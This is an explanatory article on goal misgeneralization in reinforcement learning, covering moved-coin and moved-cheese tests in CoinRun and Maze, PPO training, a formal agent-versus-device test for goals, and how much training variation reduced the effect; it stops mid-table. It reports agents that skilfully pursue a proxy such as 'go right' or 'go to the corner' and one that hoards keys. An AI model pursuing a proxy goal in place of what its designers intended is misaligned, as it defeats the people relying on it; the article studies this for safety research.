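# Moving the goal object at test time to tell target pursuit from positional habit

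## Why a goal that never moves hides what an agent has learned

The moved-object test uses an artificial agent trained on a game in which the object that earns the reward is always in the same place. While the object stays there, an agent that has learned to seek it behaves the same way, and earns the same score, as an agent that has learned only to go to that place. To tell which the agent has learned, the experimenter moves the object and records where the agent goes. An agent that seeks the object will follow it to the new location, while one that has learned only the location will go to the old one and may walk past the object on the way.

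Such agents come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. At each step the program receives an observation (in the games below, a small picture of the screen), chooses an action, and sometimes receives a numerical reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over one attempt, or episode, with later rewards counting for a little less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number just below 1. A coin therefore adds more to the return when it is collected sooner, so the best policy takes a short route. The reward doesn't show which feature of the situation made that route a good one.

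Researchers commonly tested these agents in the same levels they had trained them in. A level is one generated layout, with its walls, obstacles, start and goal object. An agent can pass such a test by memorizing which button to press when. To test for this, researchers can train the agent in one set of levels and then have it play a separate set without further learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls this zero-shot policy transfer and measures how well the agent generalizes by the difference between its scores on the two sets, the generalization gap.

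Drawing two large sets of levels by hand is too much work, so a program generates them, which is called procedural generation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, by Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, describes Procgen, OpenAI's suite of 16 small games, in which the generator picks the layout, the backgrounds, and where and when things appear. Anything the designer leaves fixed stays the same in every level, however many levels the generator produces.

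### CoinRun as published in 2018

CoinRun, a game OpenAI published in 2018, later became the standard case. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) sets out its rules. The agent controls a character that starts on the far left of the level, and a single coin lies on the far right. Between them are obstacles, some of them moving, and hitting any of them kills the character at once. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin. The episode ends when the character collects the coin, dies, or reaches 1,000 time steps.

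For each level, the generator randomly picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, then the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear, but the coin is always on the same side. The agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image centred on its character, so in a long level the coin stays out of sight until the character nears the end.

Cobbe and colleagues used the game to test how many training levels an agent needs before it can handle levels it has never seen. They trained nine agents, eight on fixed sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and the ninth on an unlimited supply, and repeated the experiment five times. According to OpenAI's plain-language account of the work, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, agents with a fixed set met each level thousands to millions of times, while the ninth met about two million levels once each. Agents that used the simpler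 of two network designs and trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. Agents with the better design and unlimited training levels solved 98% of both training and new levels.

An agent that solves 98% of new levels can jump gaps and dodge enemies in arrangements it has never met, which is good evidence that it hasn't just memorized its training levels. This result doesn't show what the agent is heading for, because the test levels came from the same generator as the training levels and also had the coin on the far right. An agent that looks for the coin and one that runs right without detecting the coin would collect the same coins and the same reward if they were equally skilled with obstacles. Testing them on more levels from this generator would not tell them apart.

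An agent can also earn much of CoinRun's reward without seeing the coin or the obstacles. To find a baseline score for each Procgen game, Cobbe and colleagues trained policies with the observations masked out. In CoinRun, these policies scored 5 out of a possible 10, presumably by running and jumping to the right.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) relates this to experimental unidentifiability, a known problem for an observer trying to infer a reward from behaviour. The behaviour is optimal under two different rewards, which would call for different behaviour only in situations the observer has not seen. More data of the same kind does not help, so someone has to change the situation to tell the two rewards apart.

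### What each hypothesis predicts

The goal object is the thing that earns the reward when collected, here the coin. Target pursuit is behaviour whose destination changes when someone moves the goal object. Positional habit is behaviour that leads to the same place or in the same direction wherever the goal object is, such as "go to the top right corner" or "keep going right". Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction between location proxies and directional proxies, where a proxy is a goal that happens to coincide with the real one during training.

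These definitions describe behaviour and assume nothing about what goes on inside the network. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats an agent's behaviour as consistent with a goal if the agent can be viewed as performing that task well. This requires neither an inner representation of the goal nor a desire to reach it.

An agent can also miss a moved coin because it no longer plays well. This is capability failure, in which the agent dies, gets stuck or acts aimlessly in the new conditions. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view unchanged but replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully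 and collected penalties throughout. Only the second outcome is goal misgeneralization, meaning competent behaviour in new conditions that serves something other than the trained reward. It can also be more harmful than capability failure, since standing still would have brought the agent almost no penalty.

In the moved-object test, the experimenter runs a trained agent, without further training, in levels where the goal object is somewhere it never was during training. The table shows what to expect from this test and from a companion test in which the experimenter moves the agent's start instead, assuming the walls stay the same.

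| What the agent has learned | Object moves, start stays | Start moves, object stays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target pursuit | Goes to the object's new position | Goes to the object |
| Habit of place | Goes to the old position | Goes to the old position and so finds the object |
| Habit of direction | Travels the old way | Travels the old way and misses the object if it no longer lies there |
| A memorized series of moves | Repeats the moves and ends at the old position | Gets stuck or wanders |

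Moving the object distinguishes target pursuit from the other three entries in the table, but it does not distinguish those three from one another. An agent that replays memorized moves, the last entry, looks exactly like one with a firm positional habit. Langosco and colleagues count such replay as a capability failure. Moving the agent's starting position exposes this failure, and so do new levels, because a memorized series of moves runs into the new walls and obstacles. An agent that still reaches the old position in a new level must have found its way there. The test should therefore use levels the agent has never seen, with the object moved as well.

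Psychologists worked out much of this logic on rats. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) reviews a long dispute over whether a rat that finds food in a maze has learned where the food is or which way to turn. In the 1940s Blodgett and McCutchan built a cross-shaped maze that allowed both kinds of learning. In the usual form of the task, the rat always starts from the north arm and the food is always in the west arm, so a rat that heads for the place and a rat that turns right do the same thing on every training run. On a single probe run, the experimenter releases the rat from the south. If it turns right again, it ends up in the east arm, and if it turns left, it returns to the place where the food was. According to Goodman, which kind of learning dominated depended on conditions such as the amount of training and what the animal could see around it. The rat experiment and the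 moved-object test both use a probe for which competing explanations predict different behavior, but the rat experiment separates two positional habits, place and direction, while the moved-object test checks for anything beyond habit.

Langosco and colleagues report that when the coin was first moved, the agents mostly ran past it to the end of the level. How often an agent reaches the object can still be misleading, because an agent can run into a coin it is not looking for.

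### A maze with 100 squares

In Procgen's Maze game, a mouse looks for a piece of cheese. The game generates each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which connects all the squares without creating any loops, so exactly one route joins any two squares if the mouse does not double back.

Suppose the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, and the experimenter can now put it on any of 100 squares in a new maze. The route from the start to the corner crosses 30 of those squares. If the cheese is on one of them, a mouse that always goes to the corner and has no interest in cheese will still step on it, collect the reward and end the episode. A cheese-seeking mouse would make the same moves, so the two recordings would be identical. If the cheese is on one of the other 70 squares, the cheese-seeker leaves the route at some junction and the corner-seeker does not. Over all 100 placements,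 the corner-seeker scores 30%, succeeding only when the cheese happens to be on its route.

This 30% is the chance rate, which is how often an agent that ignores the goal object would still touch it. The baseline agent must ignore the object but otherwise play well. A mouse that moves at random succeeds at a different rate, so it is the wrong baseline for a mouse that heads straight to the corner. Langosco and colleagues got their baseline for CoinRun by counting how often an agent would hit a coin that was invisible to it. The rate can be high; *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, puts it at 55.5% for randomly moved coins.

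One can use the chance rate to correct a raw score. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese in 65 of the 100 placements. If it never gets stuck, 30 of those successes would occur under either hypothesis. The other 35 come from the 70 placements that distinguish the hypotheses, so the mouse went after the cheese in half of them. With success rate s and chance rate c, the corrected figure is (s − c)/(1 − c), here 0.35/0.70. The formula assumes that the mouse always collects cheese lying on its route. If the mouse often gets stuck, a score of 30% could come from a clumsy cheese-seeker as easily as from a competent corner-seeker. It is therefore better to record where the mouse ended up (cheese, corner or neither) than only whether it reached the cheese.

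The difference between the 30 squares and the 70 squares can also be defined formally. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal, here the corner, is also optimal for the true goal, the cheese. A level with cheese on the route is non-distinguishing, because the best way to the corner is also the best way to the cheese, while a level with cheese off the route is distinguishing. The definition is deliberately one-sided, because it depends only on whether a mouse that follows the habit of going to the corner ever loses reward. A mouse that takes the cheese halfway along and stops there does badly at reaching the corner, but this doesn't affect how the level is classed.

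Loops would complicate the count because two equally short routes could lead to the corner, with the cheese on only one of them. A corner-seeker might or might not pick it up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "possibly" distinguishing when at least one of the best policies for the habit loses reward.

Training levels can be classified the same way. The training share, α, is the fraction of training levels in which seeking the object and following the habit lead to different places. This share is zero in CoinRun as published and in a maze game that always puts the cheese in the corner. No training level in either game penalizes the habit, so the reward cannot favour an agent that seeks the object over one that follows the habit.

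Shah and colleagues point to inductive biases and chance as factors in whether training produces an agent that pursues the object or one that goes to its usual position. Inductive biases are the built-in leanings of the network and its training method towards some solutions over others. Chance includes the random values with which the network starts. A random number called the seed fixes these values and the levels a training run samples, so two runs that differ only in their seeds could in principle learn to seek different destinations.

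The same average success rate can therefore describe different behavior. Suppose ten agents trained from different seeds each run 70 mazes with the cheese off the route, and together they reach it in 350 of the 700 episodes. Every agent may have reached the cheese in 35 of its mazes, or five agents may have always reached it and five never. In the first case, the agents have a mixed or wavering policy, and the next step is to compare the mazes they solve with the ones they don't. In the second, each agent is consistent, but training is unpredictable. The 700 episodes then give only ten observations of what training produces, and testing the same agents in more mazes would not add any. An experimenter who trains a single agent can measure how often it reaches the object, but not what share of separately trained agents follow it.

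## The first tests with moved coins and cheese, 2019 to 2022

In 2019 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed a maze experiment to find out whether a program can keep its skill in new surroundings but use it for the wrong goal. He suggested training a program in small mazes with a green arrow at the exit, then giving it a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The program might get lost, go to the exit, or go to the arrow. The exit was the real goal, and the arrow only marked it. In the experiments that followed, reaching an object earned the reward, and the object's usual place only coincided with it.

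Hubinger objected to his own plan on the grounds that if the experimenter makes two goals exactly equivalent during training, nobody should be surprised when the program learns the unintended one. He wanted a setting in which such coincidences arise naturally. He also thought the program would have to search through possible plans internally, since otherwise it would have no goal that could go wrong. Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar experiment, disagreed that search was necessary. He replied that learned rules of thumb can also work well in new places, and that an observer can infer a goal from behaviour alone.

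In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues took the idea for their maze from Hubinger and added CoinRun. Like Shah, they defined an agent's goal by its behaviour. In 2022 they presented a revised version at ICML, a machine learning conference, with Langosco as first author. Its new title, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a term Shah had proposed.

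### How the agents learned

In CoinRun's training levels, the coin stayed at the right-hand end, as in the published game. In Maze, where the cheese normally appears at random, Koch and colleagues changed the generator to always put it in the top right corner. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on new levels with the coin or the cheese placed at random.

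The agent was a convolutional neural network, which scans an image for small visual patterns and combines them into larger ones. It had no memory and received one picture at a time, so each choice depended only on the current picture. It therefore could not count its steps or play back a list of moves.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the training method, PPO. It alternates between having the current policy play for a while and going over the recording several times to update the network. The updates make actions that turned out better than expected more probable and the rest less probable.

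"Better than expected" requires an expectation, so the network has a second output, the value estimate V(s), which forecasts the return from situation s onwards. After each step the program computes a surprise, the reward just received plus the new forecast minus the old one:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The advantage of an action adds up the surprises from that step on, and each later one counts for less:

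Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Koch and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and λ to 0.95, so the weight on a prediction error halves about every 13 steps. As a result, the direct reinforcement from collecting a coin goes mainly to the last few dozen moves. Earlier moves get credit when they bring the agent into situations from which the network predicts more reward.

PPO also limits how far one round can change the policy. Let ρ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. Training then raises the average of

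min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A),

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 by the nearest limit. If the agent chose a jump with probability 0.50 and the jump paid off, the program gains by raising that probability to 0.60, but gains nothing more from this jump by going higher in the same round. According to Schulman and colleagues, going over the same recording repeatedly without such a limit often leads to destructively large changes.

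These formulas make rewarded actions more likely in pictures like those where the agent took them. They have no term for the coin, so this happens whether the network recognizes such pictures by the coin or by the wall beside it.

### What the agents did when the object moved

In CoinRun the agent generally ignored the moved coin. It got past the obstacles in levels it had never seen, sometimes touched the coin by accident, and otherwise continued to the end of the level. In Maze the agent went to its usual corner and ignored the cheese. The team also tested a CoinRun agent that other researchers had trained and published. It too ran past the coin unless it happened to bump into it, so the result isn't peculiar to one team's training.

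In their conference slides, Langosco and colleagues compare this with a capability failure in the same game, which they caused by changing the contrast of the agent's input image.

Hubinger's objection applies here, and Koch and colleagues partly accepted it. They granted that it may seem unreasonable to expect an agent to single out the coin when the coin was always at the end of the level in training. But they replied that designers of real systems face the same difficulty, since realistic environments are likely to contain features that accompany the reward in training but not afterward. The objection also does not fully explain the result, because the coin is a distinct object that a network can easily detect, and a training method with no bias toward either goal should have produced some agents that followed it.

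### The end wall or the direction

In CoinRun, an agent that goes to the end of the level could have learned either to reach the end wall or to keep moving in one direction. In an ordinary level, the wall stops the agent at the same spot either way. To distinguish the two habits, the team made the end wall permeable, and the agent continued through it in all 114 runs.

This suggests that the agent learned to move right rather than to reach the wall. It did not stop at the wall in any of the 114 runs, so if the runs were independent, it is unlikely to stop there in more than about 3% of cases. However, training episodes ended at the coin, which lay by the wall, so no agent had a chance to learn to stop there. An agent that had learned to approach the wall might keep pressing right just before reaching it and go past it. But it would then have a reason to turn round, because its destination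 would be behind it.

The value estimate, by contrast, rose near the end of the level and hardly responded to the coin across 950 images. This made sense in training, where the end of the level meant that a reward was a few steps away, but it makes the forecast false in levels with a moved coin. The network had evidently learned to predict the reward mostly from the surroundings where it used to appear, and only slightly from the coin itself.

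Koch and colleagues also computed attribution maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the value estimate. The end wall had a large effect, and the coin, enemies and saws occasionally did too. The sign of the effect was often hard to interpret, since saws sometimes appeared to raise the value estimate, so the team looked only at its size. They tentatively concluded that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

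A single goal does not explain both results. The value estimate responded to the end of the level, but the policy moved the agent past it. This is possible because the policy and the value estimate are separate outputs of a shared network, and the agent uses only the policy during play. In training, the value estimate influences the policy by determining which moves get credit, but this does not force the two to depend on the same feature. A rising value estimate is therefore poor evidence of where an agent is going. The permeable wall is a better test because it measures the agent's moves.

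### Why position might win over the coin

Koch and colleagues write that an agent is more likely to learn an unintended goal if that goal is simpler than the true one, is easier for the network to compute, or gives denser feedback. They suspected that simplicity was the reason in CoinRun. Going as far right as possible translates almost directly into pressing a button, whereas going to the coin requires the agent to find it in the picture and work out which moves lead there.

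*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* supports this suspicion with its finding that blind policies earned half of CoinRun's points. Early in training, an agent that presses right more often starts to collect coins at once. Noticing the coin helps only when it is on the screen, and by then an agent running right will usually reach it anyway. Once the agent reaches the end of nearly every level, detecting the coin brings no extra reward, so training does not reinforce it. The order in which the agent learns would then explain the outcome, even if "go to the coin" were no more complex than "go right" as a finished policy.

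Denser feedback is a less straightforward explanation, because the agent makes progress to the right at every step but CoinRun rewards it only once, for reaching the coin. Progress could still provide a training signal if the value estimate comes to rise along the way, since moves that raise the estimate would then receive credit long before the agent reaches the coin.

The same study also tested an agent in Keys and Chests, a game in which the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and each opening uses up a key. Koch and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its own inventory display. The agent had evidently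 learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to the reward. The experiment doesn't show whether it did so because keys came earlier and more often, or because every key had been useful in training.

*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, an online write-up of a summer school discussion, gives a geometrical argument for why training might favor simple goals. In a network with three adjustable numbers, each number can be treated as an axis in space. If a simple goal fixes only one number, the networks with that goal form a plane, while those with a more complex goal that fixes two form a line. A training method that moves through the space until it finds something that works is more likely to run into the plane. The write-up presents this as a guess and suggests experiments that its authors had not run.

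The argument is weaker for CoinRun than it looks, because the write-up compares "go to the end" with "pick up the coin and go to the end", which includes the first goal and so must be more complex. The relevant comparison is with "go to the coin", and nobody has counted how many parameters that goal would fix. A reader commenting under the write-up suggests looking at the order of learning instead, which fits the blind policies better.

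Koch and colleagues suggested that the habit is simple in terms of actions in Maze too, but that is harder to accept. The mouse can't reach the top right corner by repeating a single action, because the only route may lead left or down for long stretches. Heading for the corner is simpler in that the corner never moves, so the network has one less thing to look for in each new maze, but it still has to find a route there.

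### A formal test for having a goal

The claim that an agent "competently pursues the wrong goal" requires a criterion for whether the agent is pursuing a goal at all. Without one, an observer could explain any malfunction as the pursuit of a strange goal, for example by saying that an agent stuck in a corner wants to sit there. Koch and colleagues at first relied on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If the predictions work well, the thing counts as having a goal.

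*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) had already turned this idea into a calculation. The paper starts with everyday cases. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor description of a falling stone because it doesn't explain the curve of the fall, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The paper's method puts numbers on such comparisons, and it became the basis of the definition in the 2022 version after Orseau joined the team.

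The calculation starts from a trajectory τ, the record of what a program observed and did during an episode. It compares two families of explanation. An agent, in this technical sense, has some goal g and at each step takes a best action towards it, apart from occasional errors. A device has no goal and follows a fixed table d that assigns an action to each kind of observation. Each explanation receives a prior weight w, and the probability of the trajectory under a family is the weighted average over its members:

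p_agt(τ) = Σ w_g · p(τ | g)

p_dev(τ) = Σ w_d · p(τ | d)

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which a policy earns little reward in the new environment and its trajectories there are more probable under the agent family than under the device family. If reward is low but the trajectories are more probable under the device family, it is a capability failure.

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a small grid with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. A path straight to one balloon was about 940 times more probable under the agents than under the devices. A 66-step path to another balloon, which could have been reached in 36, still favoured the agents by nearly 100,000 to one, because reaching that balloon at all was difficult. A path that followed the walls favoured the devices by more than ten million to one. The rule "when there is a wall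 in front, turn right" explains this path more simply than saying that the thing "wants to avoid walls", as a casual observer might.

The team that ran the moved-coin tests then checked the definition on four types of trajectory in a 20 by 20 grid. Each type has a usual start, a usual goal square, and a random start where the trajectory actually begins.

| Type of trajectory | Where the goal object is | What the path does | Result the definition should give |
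| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | Usual square | Takes the shortest path to the object | Agent, high reward |
| Goal misgeneralization | Random square | Takes the shortest path to the usual square | Agent, low reward |
| Capability failure | Usual square | Wanders at random for 50 steps, but follows the old route to the end if it happens to cross it | Device, low reward unless it finds the route |
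| Robust agent | Random square | Takes the shortest path to the object | Agent, high reward |

The capability failure in this table corresponds to an agent that has memorized one route and cannot cope with a new starting point. The team generated all four types from written rules, not trained networks, and modelled the misgeneralizing type on the behaviour they had seen in Maze. The agent family predicts a shortest path to a square but not a random walk, so the check shows that the calculation can sort clean examples. It doesn't show how the calculation would sort the CoinRun agent, whose path includes jumps and waits that have no equivalent in a grid.

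In Orseau's own results, 100 steps by a random walker favored the device explanation over the agent explanation by only about 12 to one. Both fit worse than the correct explanation, that the walker picks each of its four moves with equal probability. Calling the walker a device therefore means only that the agent explanation fits even worse.

### How the choice of devices decides the result

The prior weights have a large influence. Suppose the grid has no inner walls, and a program moves right along one row from the left edge to the right edge, with the goal object somewhere off that row. The 2022 version treats every accessible square as a possible goal and weights them equally, so "it is going to the square at the right end" gets a weight of about 1/400. The device explanation needs only one line of its table, "if the square ahead is empty, move right", and since there are four possible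 moves, a quarter of all tables contain that line. Both explanations predict every step equally well, so the device explanation comes out about 100 times more probable because of its larger prior weight.

Each additional situation that requires a particular entry in the table divides the device's weight by four. If a path requires five such entries, the device's weight is 1/1,024, and the agent is the better explanation if it fits the path equally well. So whether running right counts as having a goal depends partly on how many squares the grid has and how many kinds of obstacle are in the way.

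The devices have a different handicap in a maze, because the team let them see only the type of square directly ahead. The mouse must go straight on at one junction and turn at the next, though the square ahead is open both times, so a table based on that square cannot produce both moves except by error. A device that received the whole picture could produce both. The trained network is itself such a device, since it has no memory and turns each picture into probabilities for the next move. If such devices were allowed, the result would depend on how much weight one gives to a table large enough to cover whole pictures, compared with a short description of a goal.

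Orseau and colleagues recognized this dependence and described their result as subjective, a probability relative to the observer's background knowledge. If the observer allows every computable device and gives more weight to those with shorter programs, the devices include a general interpreter that can imitate any agent. An agent explanation can then never beat a device explanation by more than a margin set by the interpreter's length. If the observer also penalizes devices for computing time, their weights can fall so low that everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues proposed lowering the weights of the goals to compensate.

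The result also depends on which kinds of agents are permitted. In one of their tests, the thing moved towards one balloon, then turned to another before arriving. The agent family won by more than a billion to one when it included agents that can switch goals, but would have lost by more than a billion to one without them. The 2022 version doesn't include goal switching. A mouse that set off for the corner and turned aside for the cheese halfway could therefore be classified as a device, although a person watching would probably see two goals in succession.

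Dennett's stance involves both beliefs and desires, but the calculation for the grid compares only goals. A mouse that wants cheese and expects it in the corner would walk to the same place as a mouse that wants the corner. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) develops a later framework in which the observer attributes to a system beliefs that change with new information. Under such a scheme, a mouse that wants cheese should stop expecting it in the corner once it sees the cheese elsewhere. If the mouse still walks to the corner, that is evidence against the explanation that it wants cheese.

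### Is "always move right" a goal or a reflex?

The permeable wall provides the best argument that the CoinRun agent was following a reflex. An agent with a destination would stop on reaching it, and this one had no such stopping point. Its behaviour resembles that of the wall-follower, which also looked purposeful until somebody wrote down its rule. Handling obstacles does not require a goal either. A network without memory that reacts to the current image could implement a short list of reactions such as "run right, jump at a gap, jump at an enemy". On open ground, the definition's calculation also favours the device explanation.

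A reactive agent can still have a goal in Dennett's sense. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can choose strong moves from the current board without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win" is brief and predicts a good deal of its behavior. The CoinRun agent likewise takes different actions in each new level, but they all get it further right. A goal also doesn't need an end point. In the general form of the method, a goal can assign value to any step of a trajectory, so "the further right the better" qualifies. The 2022 version could not have found this goal because it allowed only squares as goals.

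The two readings predict different behaviour in a level where the way right is blocked and the only route round the obstacle leads left for some distance. An agent with a list of rightward reactions would stay at the obstacle, while a sufficiently skilled agent whose goal is to be further right would turn back and go round. The permeable wall does not distinguish the readings, since both agents would pass through it. For CoinRun, the reflex is the simpler reading as long as a well-timed jump clears every obstacle in the level.

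The Maze agent is a stronger example of goal pursuit because its mazes already require detours. To reach the top right corner of a maze it has never seen, a mouse must often move away from the corner first, and a habit of pressing up and right would leave it in a dead end. Wall-following could still get it there, because a mouse that keeps one side against the wall in a maze without loops eventually visits every square. But such a mouse would enter many dead ends on the way and pick up any cheese in them. A mouse that takes the direct route to the corner across many mazes, passing cheese a few squares to the side, is therefore not following the wall.

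## How much variation in training was enough in the first measurements, 2021 to 2022

The CoinRun agents that ran past moved coins had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, so the natural next step was to move the coin during training too. A designer can leave the coin at the end of most levels and put it anywhere in the others. The training share is the fraction of levels in which the coin can be anywhere. The designer can instead move the coin in every level but keep it within a limited area, such as the last fifth of the level. This area is called the placement range.

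These two schemes allow different positional habits. When only a small share of training levels have a randomly placed coin, "go to the end" gets the coin in nearly every level, although coins appear in all parts of the level over the whole of training. When the coin is always placed within a narrow range, the exact end is often the wrong place, but a rule such as "go to the last fifth and look for the coin there" always works, and the agent never encounters a coin anywhere else.

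### Random coins in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, each with randomly placed coins in a different percentage of its training levels. They tested all the agents in levels where every coin was at a random, reachable spot, and counted a miss when an agent passed the coin and went on to the end of the level. Misses were much less frequent with random coins in 2% of training levels than with none, and they became rarer still as the percentage rose. One reader of the graph in the 2021 version estimated that going from none to 2% cut misses to about a third. Langosco and colleagues do not state how many agents they trained at each percentage, so small differences between neighbouring percentages may be due to chance.

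Fewer than 2% of training levels penalized the habit, because agents touch many randomly placed coins by accident. *CoinRun* repeated the training with fixed coins, and its agent still collected 59.13% of the moved coins in 50,000 test levels. If running right fails in the remaining 41% or so, placing coins randomly in 2% of training levels penalizes the habit in about 0.8% of them, or some 800 of the team's usual 100,000. A coin was worth 10 points, so an agent that never gave up the habit would have lost about 0.08 points per level on average.

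Levels with a missed coin probably took up more than 0.8% of the training, which makes it less surprising that so small a loss changed what the agents learned. Reaching the end of the level without the coin does not end the episode. In the videos Shah and colleagues published of their own fixed-coin agent, such an episode runs until it times out, with no reward. Suppose an ordinary level takes 100 steps and a timed-out one takes the full 1,000. In 1,000 levels, the 8 with a missed coin would last 8,000 steps and the other 992 would last 99,200, so the failures would fill about 7% of the playing time. PPO collects a fixed number of steps before each update, so each long failure supplies more of its data than a short success does.

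These failures plausibly change the agent's behaviour through the value estimate. An agent without memory has no record of passing a coin a hundred steps ago, but its current observation shows that there is no coin beside the end wall. After enough episodes without reward, the network should predict little reward from that observation. The drop in predicted reward then makes the agent less likely to repeat the moves that led there. Over many updates, the low prediction can spread back to earlier observations, until it reaches the one in which the coin is disappearing behind the character. Passing the coin then immediately lowers the predicted reward. This follows from PPO's formulas, but Langosco and colleagues did not track the change through training to see whether it happened this way.

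Varied layouts alone had not taught agents to look for the coin, so a designer has to know which fixed feature to vary. Shah and colleagues recommend more diverse training as one remedy, but say its core difficulty is that designers must foresee all the relevant kinds of diversity. In CoinRun, the experimenters already knew that the coin's position would change.

### Misses and deaths came from different levels

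Langosco and colleagues plotted misses alongside how often the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. They counted misses in levels with randomly placed coins, but counted deaths in the agents' training levels, where the coin was usually at the end. The 2021 version read as though both counts came from levels with randomly placed coins, while the 2022 version is more specific about where each came from.

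The two counts come from different levels, so subtracting their sum from the total doesn't give the number of successes. An agent that missed 10% of random coins and died in 15% of its training levels did not necessarily collect the other 75% of random coins. It might have died more often in the levels with random coins, because reaching the coin could take a difficult jump, or less often, because collecting a coin halfway along ends the episode before the character meets the remaining obstacles.

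The difference also matters for the main result, because an agent that dies before the end of a level does not count as having missed the coin. If training with random coins made agents clumsier, their misses would fall even if they were no more inclined to seek coins. The 2021 graph gives some cause for concern, because agents died and got stuck more often as the percentage of random coins rose. To work out how much of the fall in misses deaths could explain, we need both counts from the same levels. For example, if misses fell by 20 percentage points and deaths rose by 5, the deaths could account for at most a quarter of the improvement.

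The rise in deaths is hard to interpret. A reader of the 2021 version suggested that the agents may have learned that running right was not enough before they learned to do anything better. Seeking coins may also take longer to learn, and every agent had the same amount of training. The test levels differed too, since agents trained with more random coins were also tested for deaths in levels with more random coins. Testing every agent in both kinds of level, and recording in each episode whether it reached the coin, reached the end or died, would separate the effect of lost skill from the effect of the levels.

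Even the agent trained with every coin at the end missed coins less often than the invisible-coin baseline of Langosco and colleagues. It therefore seems to have had a slight tendency to collect a coin it could see, which training with a few randomly placed coins could have strengthened. If so, the 2% result would be a measure of how little variation is needed to strengthen an existing tendency, which may be easier than creating one.

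### Cheese in a corner region

In Maze, the same team placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner during training, and varied the region's size from 1, the fixed corner, to 16. They then tested the agents in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Performance improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Langosco and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that the agents still went to the corner when it no longer perfectly predicted the cheese's location. As in the CoinRun series, they don't report the number of runs for each size.

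Going to the exact corner must have failed often in these mazes. In a region 5 squares on a side, the route to the corner crosses at least 5 of the 25 squares. If it crosses 9, a mouse that goes straight to the corner misses the cheese in 16 of 25 placements, or 64% of its training levels. The comparable figure for the CoinRun agents with 2% random coins is about 0.8%. A 2023 study looked more closely at the agent with the 5-by-5 region.

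The improvement with larger regions is partly mechanical. In a maze 20 squares on a side, a region with a side of 10 covers a quarter of the squares and one with a side of 16 covers 64%, so cheese placed anywhere in the maze lands inside the larger region much more often. An agent that could find cheese only within its training region would therefore score better as the region grew. Testing only with cheese outside the region would remove this effect. The agents did poorly with small and medium-sized regions despite the overlap, which makes their reliance on location more striking.

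### Coins in the last fifth of the level

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the CoinRun experiment with a range of coin positions in training and got a much more favourable result. They modified the game to set the coin's horizontal position as a percentage of the level's length, then dropped the coin from above until it landed on something solid. An agent trained with the coin always at the end ran past coins in the middle of the level, as in the earlier experiment, but an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% collected coins anywhere in the level.

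For each range, the coin's position varied in steps of 10% of the level's length. The rightmost 20% contains three positions, at 80%, 90% and 100%, and the whole level contains eleven. If the test drew evenly from all eleven, about eight in every eleven test levels placed the coin where the agent trained on that range had never encountered one.

Shah and colleagues trained agents with ten seeds. For each seed, they kept the network version that earned the most reward during training and ran it for 1,000 episodes. Their training set contained almost 100 million levels, and they tested on levels outside it. They scored the agents by average reward, with 10 points for a coin, so an average of 9 means the agents collected 90% of the coins. The same average could come from nine agents that always reach the coin and one that never does.

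They also made the coin invisible and tested the fixed-coin agent again. Its reward hardly changed, so it had been reaching coins by accident. This control is better than a chance rate from another policy because it keeps the agent's own way of running and jumping. The result differs from that of Langosco and colleagues, whose fixed-coin agent did somewhat better than the invisible-coin baseline, possibly because of where the coins lay or how the agents learned. Either way, the DeepMind agents learned to follow the coin from a starting point where they showed almost no sign of noticing it.

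| Experiment | Object's position in training | Agent and training levels | Test | Runs | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
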